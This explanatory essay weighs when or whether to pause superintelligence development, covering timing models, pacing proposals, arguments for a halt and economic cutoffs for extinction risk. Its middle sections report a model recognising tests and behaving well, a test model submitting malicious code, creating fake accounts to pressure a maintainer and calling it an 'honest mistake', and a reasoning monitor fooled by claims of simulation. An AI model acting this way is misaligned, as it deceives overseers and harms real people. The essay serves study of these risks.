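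Suppose a new system has a 50 per cent risk. Safety work reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 90 per cent for the first three months, 50 per cent for the next year, and 10 per cent after that. The risk falls to 28 per cent after three months and to 14 per cent a year later. According to the thresholds in the table, waiting is worthwhile throughout those 15 months. Once progress slows to 10 per cent a year, any risk below 19 per cent is low enough to launch, so the best delay is 15 months. If progress had been 10 per cent a year from the start, the best delay would have been nine years.

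Bostrom calls the resulting strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then slow down and perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the first stage is even worthwhile, because a month spent with the finished system improves safety more than a month spent preparing for it. He also doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI becomes possible, but thinks company leaders or governments may have a real choice about when to deploy it.

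The advice depends on two assumptions. The first is that the burst of safety progress will happen. Bostrom chose the lengths and speeds of the stages to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. Amodei offers some support from experience when he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is much less hopeful. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research.

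If Lifland is right, the risk could still be far too high when a short pause ends. The death rate also matters. In the 15-month example, the simple model with the actual death rate has a threshold of 6 per cent, so the pause could last up to eight years longer. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the threshold rises to about 15 per cent, and 15 months is enough again.

The model's other assumption is that a system is harmless until it is launched. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, and that companies may instead put a superintelligence to work gradually. The danger could also start earlier, while researchers are testing the system, and company insiders already report trouble controlling unreleased models. If a system could escape or deceive its testers, building it quickly would be part of the risk, and the time to slow down would be before it is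 built.

Theft could also remove the option to pause. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, thinks that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Otherwise China could steal the system partway through, and the companies could not slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano's pause would come earlier than Bostrom's and would be meant to make a later pause possible.

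### Letting test results set the date

A fixed delay is a poor plan when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom's testing model therefore replaces the launch date with a policy, a rule for deciding whether to launch or wait given the test results so far.

The system starts with one of seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, and developers consider each equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass would lower the developers' estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure would raise it to about 64 per cent. They update the estimate in the same way after every later test, and launch once the losses from waiting longer would exceed the gains.

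Under the best policy, developers usually launch within a year or two if the system started out fairly safe, and wait longer if it was dangerous. The tests increase expected value, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by preventing a reckless one. The improvement is small in percentage terms, which Bostrom partly attributes to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

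These tests can identify a terrible system, but they cannot reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. That is a serious limitation because the thresholds in his timing models often fall in or near that range. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. But a system that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over could pass every time, and each pass would give its developers unwarranted confidence. Some models already hide their reasoning at times, so tests would also have to check what a system is doing internally.

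Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision. A company may be unwilling to delay a release if it has promised investors a date, or may feel unable to if a rival is a month behind.

### "Pacing the frontier"

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement arguing that the industry as a whole should keep its options open. They warned that automating AI research might make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing progress deliberately. They did not call for using those tools yet. The signatories, who included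 Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, know from their own work how fast the technology is moving.

Amodei took up the phrase for his own plan in September. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can change the chance of disaster by how they train, test and restrain their systems, so he rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds. He proposes a law with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on both recursive self-improvement and the general pace of progress.

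He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wants developers to be willing, or legally required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So his plan includes a conditional stop for individual models and, in principle, for the whole company. However, he doesn't say what test result would trigger the company-wide stop, and his plan gives no one outside Anthropic the power to order it.

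Lifland wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei has in mind an extra year or two, while Lifland expects it to take many years, in which case the American lead over China is far too short for a domestic slowdown to be enough.

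## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Building a system, testing it and then deciding whether to launch it works only if people can trust the tests. Those who want to stop now think that nobody could trust them for a superintelligence. Their case has five premises:

1. Present methods of building AI give no assurance that a superintelligence would have the goals its developers intended.
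2. If its goals turned out to be wrong, people could not undo the damage.
3. Tests cannot show in advance that it is safe.
4. A halt would postpone most of the benefits of superintelligence, and people could still have them later.
5. Less general AI can supply some of those benefits in the meantime.

They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence until someone has shown that it is safe. Their claim about tests separates them from people who only want the option to pause, because if tests worked, developers could build the system and hold it back if it failed them. But unreliable tests alone would not justify a halt. In the earlier example, where holding back was worth 80 per cent as much as a successful launch, developers who learned nothing from their tests should hold back only if they put the chance of disaster above 20 per cent. For the argument to work, the risk must therefore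 also be serious and waiting must sacrifice fairly little.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in". The statement relies on the premise that nobody can yet show in advance that superintelligence would be safe. It puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince other scientists, rather than on critics. Public buy-in is a separate condition because people might reject a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, but the statement does not define it.

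Supporters don't have to think extinction is likely. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who thought 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the risk.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Yudkowsky and Soares do think extinction is close to certain, and they rely mainly on the claims about present methods and irreversible failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI would lead to human extinction.

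Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can correct the line that causes a fault. An AI model is produced by an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more until the model's outputs score well. Developers can look up every weight, but they cannot tell from the weights what goal the model is pursuing, or give it a goal by editing them. They can choose which outputs training rewards, but a model could earn the same rewards while pursuing any of several goals.

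Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something that merely accompanied its rewards during training. Almost any such goal would give it a use for the resources people need to live.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also relies on the claim about methods. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. He sees no technical solution in sight, and adds that even if one scientist found one, another company could rush ahead without it. He also fears that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence so easy to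 build that nobody could monitor it. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Developers can influence how their models behave, so extinction is not nearly certain even without any assurance about a system's goals. Anthropic has some evidence of this from Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. It gave a half-trained version more exercises that reward respecting limits, then measured "biased reasoning", in which a model argues its way to a convenient conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 10. This version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model, partly because employees found it more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake. A company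 can therefore choose a less safe version of a model because people prefer to use it.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Their case for a halt is easier to defend than one that depends on near-certain extinction, because it requires only that present methods leave a substantial risk.

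Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence differently from other dangerous technologies because people could not learn from the failure. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars or engineered pandemics, terrible as they would be. If a superintelligence permanently took power from people, nobody could correct the mistake. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems already too capable for people to recover from a failure, so success with weaker systems might be a poor guide.

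### Why a passed test may not show safety

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives three reasons why tests before release fail:

- A model in public use meets far more situations than testers can try. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.
- A capable model may recognise a test and behave well, or hide what it can do, until the test is over. Testers can trust the results only if the model is not deceiving them, which is part of what they are trying to find out.
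- Testers have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. A dangerously persuasive model could manipulate them, so they would have to rule out that ability before starting the tests meant to detect it.

Häggström concludes that the procedure is largely circular and "strictly speaking, useless". Since nobody knows which model will be the first truly dangerous one, he thinks developers should assume it is the one they are testing now.

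Safety tests are still useful when a system fails them, because a safe system has little reason to pretend to be dangerous. A failure can therefore be a good reason to hold the system back, even if a pass does little to justify launching it.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much testing can miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and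 then tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the incident does not show what Mythos 5 would do in ordinary use.

Before releasing the model, Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models, though the assessment mentioned occasional reckless actions. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in a separate incident, when it uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, which illustrates Häggström's point about untried situations.

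AISI and Anthropic then investigated the July incident separately. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), re-created the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's written reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

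Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the code library incident. Both investigations found that newer models attacked far less. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may partly explain this, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

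Anthropic found a similar improvement when it re-created the code library incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the setting was simulated, which it was, so they might treat real targets differently. The experiment with extra exercises makes it plausible that training explains some of the improvement, but nobody knows how much.

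A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can still miss bad behaviour. Anthropic applied one of its AI monitors to the code library incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the setting as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic showed it only the actions. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

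Outside testers also depend on companies for access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Still, the failures observed so far have been limited. Anthropic examined four of its own incidents and found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise it had set, did not coordinate with one another and showed no goals beyond the task. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably make models respect limits or detect every failure beforehand. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because recklessly trying to finish an exercise is very different from planning to seize power.

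Supporters of a halt would also expect limited harm from systems that people can still switch off, so evidence of limited harm does little to refute their claim about systems that people could not switch off. Developers also don't always notice a failure quickly. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, and the company found it more than six months later.

### What a halt would cost

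Supporters of a halt argue that people could still build superintelligence after a long wait, whereas extinction would end every chance of it. Hendrycks relies on this argument and on the usefulness of less general AI. He described his proposed pause as indefinite, which makes it closer to a ban. Constantin reports that it would apply to the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and spend the time making them more secure and reliable. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years.

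He also said that the leading companies, apart from Google, have few people working on health care because their revenue comes from coding. If so, stopping these companies' largest training runs might delay medical progress less than their leaders' hopes for cures suggest. Aguirre (2026) makes a similar case in *Statement*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he heads. He wants to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, and thinks "controllable AI tools" can still drive scientific discovery and cure diseases.

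But nobody knows whether narrow tools such as AlphaFold could make enough progress on a problem like ageing. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would mean giving up some beneficial capabilities. People could keep using today's general models, however, so they would lose only further improvements.

People who died during the wait would lose the benefits. Whether this is reason enough to reject a halt depends partly on the risk. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's timing model supports a wait of up to 20 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. For a starting risk of 99 per cent, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the same formula gives up to 27 years, or about 18 with discounting and a doubled quality of life. Someone who shares their view of the risk can therefore support a halt of around two decades even if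 they count only people now alive, but would need another reason to support one lasting a century.

### What could end the halt

These calculations assume that safety research continues during the halt. But Bostrom expects the fastest progress when researchers can study the real system, and Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If they are right, a ban on stronger systems could delay the research needed to lift it. In the extreme case where a halt brought no progress in safety, people would die during the wait and the launch would be no safer at the end of it. Under Bostrom's model with the actual death rate, launching would then be the better choice at any risk below about 90 per cent.

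That extreme is unlikely, because researchers understand so little about existing models that they have plenty to study without building stronger ones. Hendrycks's proposal would give companies time for some of this work. Häggström's point about testers also applies to researchers, because studying a more dangerous system is risky. But if some alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, work on today's models may not be enough to solve them.

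The demand for scientific consensus is also hard to meet. If passing a test cannot show that a system is safe, scientists will need another reason to agree that it is. A theory of how a model's weights produce its goals might provide one, if it could predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Scientists have no such theory for today's models, and Scher and colleagues accept that a halt might last for decades.

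Häggström wants developers to demonstrate convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. A stricter demand for certainty would in effect be a demand for a permanent ban, which is what the US senator Bernie Sanders wants, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, prefers a target date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 because it thinks people can slow its development but not prevent it. A date would assure people that the wait will end, but researchers might still not know how to make superintelligence safe by then.

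## How much extinction risk higher incomes and longer lives can justify

Bostrom's models measure the gains from superintelligence mainly in years of life. Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and some economists have tried to work out how much extinction risk that would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs higher incomes and longer lives against the chance that AI kills everyone. He uses simple models to find out which assumptions determine whether AI development should stop, without claiming to know the answer. One of the most important is γ, which measures how fast extra income loses its value.

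### How long to run a risky AI

Suppose a society can switch on an AI that makes consumption, the amount people spend on goods and services, grow by g = 10 per cent a year. Each year the AI runs, it has a probability δ of killing everyone. The society chooses how many years to run it before switching it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, their consumption then stays constant forever.

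Comparing income with survival requires putting a dollar value on life. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. This means that people would pay about $1,000 each to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, so 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that sum. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average US consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

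Running the AI for one more year makes consumption 10 per cent higher from then on. If δ is 1 per cent, the extra year also destroys, on average, 1 per cent of everyone's future, and each year of that future is worth six times what people consume in it. The loss is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the extra year is worthwhile. If δ is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and the society should never switch the AI on.

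More generally, let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people whose consumption is c times today's level. Another year is worthwhile as long as δ · v(c) is less than g, so the best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ

With δ at 1 per cent, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. Growth itself brings this about, because richer people gain less from another dollar and have a better life to lose. How soon it happens depends on γ:

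- If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is about 55. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three.
- If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. The society runs the AI for only 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of about 4 per cent.

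American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A society with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a gain three times as large. With γ at 2, it would stop taking that risk once people were about 50% richer than they are now.

Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", and they give completely different answers. His growth rate is also generous, at five times the American average of the past 150 years. With growth of 5 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, g/δ would be only 5, and the society should again never start. Jones's later *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gains to come slowly. Most work is a chain of tasks, and the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest, so growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. The dangers may come sooner, because somebody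 who misuses AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one link.

### Why even infinite wealth is worth little risk

Jones also considers a now-or-never choice like Bostrom's, in which adopting AI carries a single immediate risk of extinction. He assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. That death rate is closer to the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent than Bostrom's 2.5 per cent is. Jones's cutoff, like Bostrom's limit, is the highest acceptable risk.

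If γ is 2, a year of life has a wellbeing of 7 − 1/c in Jones's units. That is 6 at today's consumption, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Economists call such utility bounded. Even if AI immediately made everyone infinitely rich, each year would be only a sixth better than a year today, which would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would gradually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the cutoff to about 7 per cent. If γ is 3, the cutoff is 2.6 per cent.

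| γ | 10% growth only | Infinite wealth only | Halved mortality only | 10% growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25% | 27% |

The figures for halved mortality alone come from putting ordinary growth of 2 per cent into Jones's formula. He reports the others himself.

If utility is exactly logarithmic, wellbeing has no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner in their model would accept the certain extinction of humanity about 42 years after AI took over, given logarithmic utility, growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent. They prefer γ above 1, because most of the estimates they cite from people's behaviour are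 above 1. They add that these estimates concern ordinary choices about money, and that nobody knows whether they also apply to how people feel about extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also show how much the cutoff depends on the assumed value of life. In the same scenario, they find a cutoff of 45 per cent with logarithmic utility but only 0.28 per cent when γ is 1.5. Jones's formula gives about 10 per cent when γ is 1.5 and growth is 10 per cent, and Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth, which should raise the cutoff. Theirs is lower mainly because their figures imply that a year of life is worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. Jones's value is much closer to what Americans pay for safety, so 0.28 per cent is probably far too low.

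Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, reports an objection by the economist Philip Trammell to treating the ceiling as fixed. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics, so new inventions may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it. If AI doubled the ceiling for γ = 2 and nothing else could, the cutoff for infinite wealth would rise from 7 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Someone can therefore accept a high γ and still tolerate a large risk, but only if they expect AI to make possible a far better kind of life, rather than just more of what people can already buy.

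### Longer lives matter more than wealth

Jones's cutoffs rise sharply if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200. With 10 per cent growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 27 per cent when γ is 3.

This happens because extra years of life are in the same units as the years people put at risk. A rich person may have little use for more money, but another year of good life can be worth as much as the year before it. In the model, the value placed on future years falls by 2 per cent a year, of which 1 point is the death rate and 1 point is discounting, after an allowance for births. At that rate, a steady stream of good years is worth 50 times its first year. Halving the death rate lowers the rate to 1.5 per cent, which makes the stream worth about 67 times its first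 year. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, a society would break even if it accepted a 25 per cent chance of losing everything in exchange for the lower death rate.

When γ is 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on longer life. Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent would be too high if AI only raised incomes, but acceptable if it also halved mortality. Irving's 50 per cent would be too high in both cases. If people lived for 1,400 years, as Bostrom hopes, Jones's cutoff would rise to about 50 per cent for γ = 2. That is still far below Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent, mainly because Jones discounts the future.

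With almost logarithmic utility, by contrast, faster growth alone justifies slightly more risk than halved mortality alone. A person can support a dangerous launch on economic grounds only if they believe that extra income stays very valuable as people get richer.

Like Bostrom's limit, the cutoff falls if longer life is uncertain. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of halving mortality, and otherwise brought only faster growth, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 8 per cent instead of 29. If narrow medical AI halved mortality first, superintelligence would add only wealth, and the cutoff would be about 4 per cent. But if superintelligence could then halve mortality again, the gain to weigh against the risk would still be substantial.

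### Waiting while the risk falls

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work reduces the danger, and that his cutoffs apply once the risk cannot be reduced further. Houlden adds such a delay to the model in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Houlden also lets incomes grow by 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off, whereas in Jones's version incomes stop growing when the AI is turned off.

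Ordinary growth makes a risky AI less attractive, because a society that switches it off still gets richer. With almost logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. If γ is 2, the best running time in Jones's model falls from 4.5 years to zero at any discount rate below about 7 per cent.

Houlden then allows a pause before the AI starts, with each year of waiting cutting the AI's yearly risk by 10 or 20 per cent. In the original results, a pause was best only if safety improved quickly and either the discount rate was low or utility was close to logarithmic. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had made the code return a local optimum instead of the global one. With the code corrected, a pause of some length is best in more cases.

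A pause can be attractive even when γ is high. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 per cent, and the AI brings growth of 30 per cent with a yearly extinction risk that starts at 1 per cent. If each year of waiting cuts that risk by about 10 per cent, the best pause is roughly 15 years. People lose little by postponing extra wealth when it would add little to their wellbeing, while each reduction in the risk protects everything they already have.

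The case leaves out medical benefits, and therefore the people who would die waiting for them. A long pause is thus easier to defend to someone who mainly wants faster growth than to someone who expects AI to cure fatal diseases soon.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Societies can also pay to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much of national income should go towards making it less dangerous.

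Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it infected. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, as people cut back their activity to avoid infection. Many AI experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount to give up. The response to Covid-19 still shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of death well below 1 per cent.

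The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the American GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the cost and pay 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year. Spending that much would be justified if it removed the whole risk, but real spending would remove only part of it.

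Jones therefore models how much safety spending reduces the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety work could eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, leaving 0.75 per cent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or if a life is worth only $5 million, the best share is still 8.3 per cent.

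Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the initial risk, from 0 to 2 per cent, and for the effectiveness of spending, from almost nothing to almost complete. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the best share was zero in 13 per cent of the simulations.

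The best amount to spend is zero when there is little risk to remove or when money does little to remove it. In the main case, the first dollar spent buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep it. Effectiveness is also the part of the model with the least evidence, because nobody has measured how much a given budget lowers the chance of extinction. The 65 per cent is the share of Jones's combinations of assumptions that favour substantial spending, not the probability that such spending is right.

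Even so, actual spending appears to be far below his figures. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. No reliable current total exists for spending on AI safety, but Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million for 2020. If spending had grown a hundredfold since then, it would still be only $5 billion, less than 2 per cent of Jones's $310 billion. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, straightforward to justify.

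Safety researchers might not be able to use $100 billion well next year. Few people have the necessary training, and researchers also need computing power that AI companies use for other things. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where the computing power for safety research could come from. In Gan's scenario, AI progresses in 18 months from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. The company developing it starts with half its computing power in research on new capabilities, 45 per cent serving customers and an assumed 5 per cent in safety research. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger starts smaller. Customers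 lose about 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

These reductions depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works. If those assumptions are roughly right, safety spending is valuable but doesn't lower the risk enough for someone who expects only wealth from AI, because 14 per cent is well above Jones's cutoff of 4.9 per cent for γ = 2.

Companies could instead take the computing power from capability research. That would slow AI down, giving safety researchers more time but delaying AI's benefits. In Gan's main case, this becomes the smaller sacrifice once capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's computing power. According to one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that went to capability research, slowing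 AI down may be the less harmful way to free up computing power for safety.

### What the models leave out

In Jones's models, everyone either dies or lives on in greater comfort. People might instead survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Counting that possibility would lower the acceptable risk, by an amount that depends on how bad such a life would be. The models also leave out relief from pain and disability, including only the extra years that medicine provides, so Jones's cutoffs may be too low for people who are ill.

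Jones also gives extra years of life their full value, apart from discounting. Without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, at the rate set by Bostrom's medium γ of 0.26, the figure falls to about 40 per cent. The γ of 2 in Jones's tables applies only to money, so a person can be very cautious about gambling for income but much less so about gambling for a longer life.

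The price of $10 million per life comes from choices about small risks, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of death. It is a reasonable guide to what people would pay to remove a 1 per cent risk, but a much weaker one for a one-in-three chance of extinction, which nobody has faced in a market. The figure is also for the United States, and people with very low incomes might accept more risk for the same proportional gain.

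Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about their children can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction, which would kill the children too. If people care about this difference, the cutoffs should be lower.

The spending model's main case leaves out future generations. When Jones adds one future generation, as large as today's population, the best share of GDP to spend on safety rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

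## Whether future generations count

Counting one future generation nearly doubled the share of income that Jones would spend on AI safety, and there could be many more. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites a calculation by astronomer Carl Sagan. If humanity lasted another 10 million years at a constant population, with 100-year lifespans, there could be 500 trillion future people.

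On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count even though their existence depends on present choices. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Bostrom's timing models use the person-affecting view, and their answer about timing changes enormously without it.

### Why extinction might be worse than everyone's death

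Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit considered the difference between the two wars much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the reverse. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would also prevent every later life.

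Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues put versions of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public, with 80 per cent of people dying in the smaller catastrophe. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but when asked the question in its plainest form, they did not find the step from the smaller catastrophe to extinction uniquely bad.

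In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied similar reasoning to delays in technology. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the roughly 10 trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, with 10 billion people around each star. Every second of delay would then mean that more than 10 trillion possible lives were never lived. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction would waste all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

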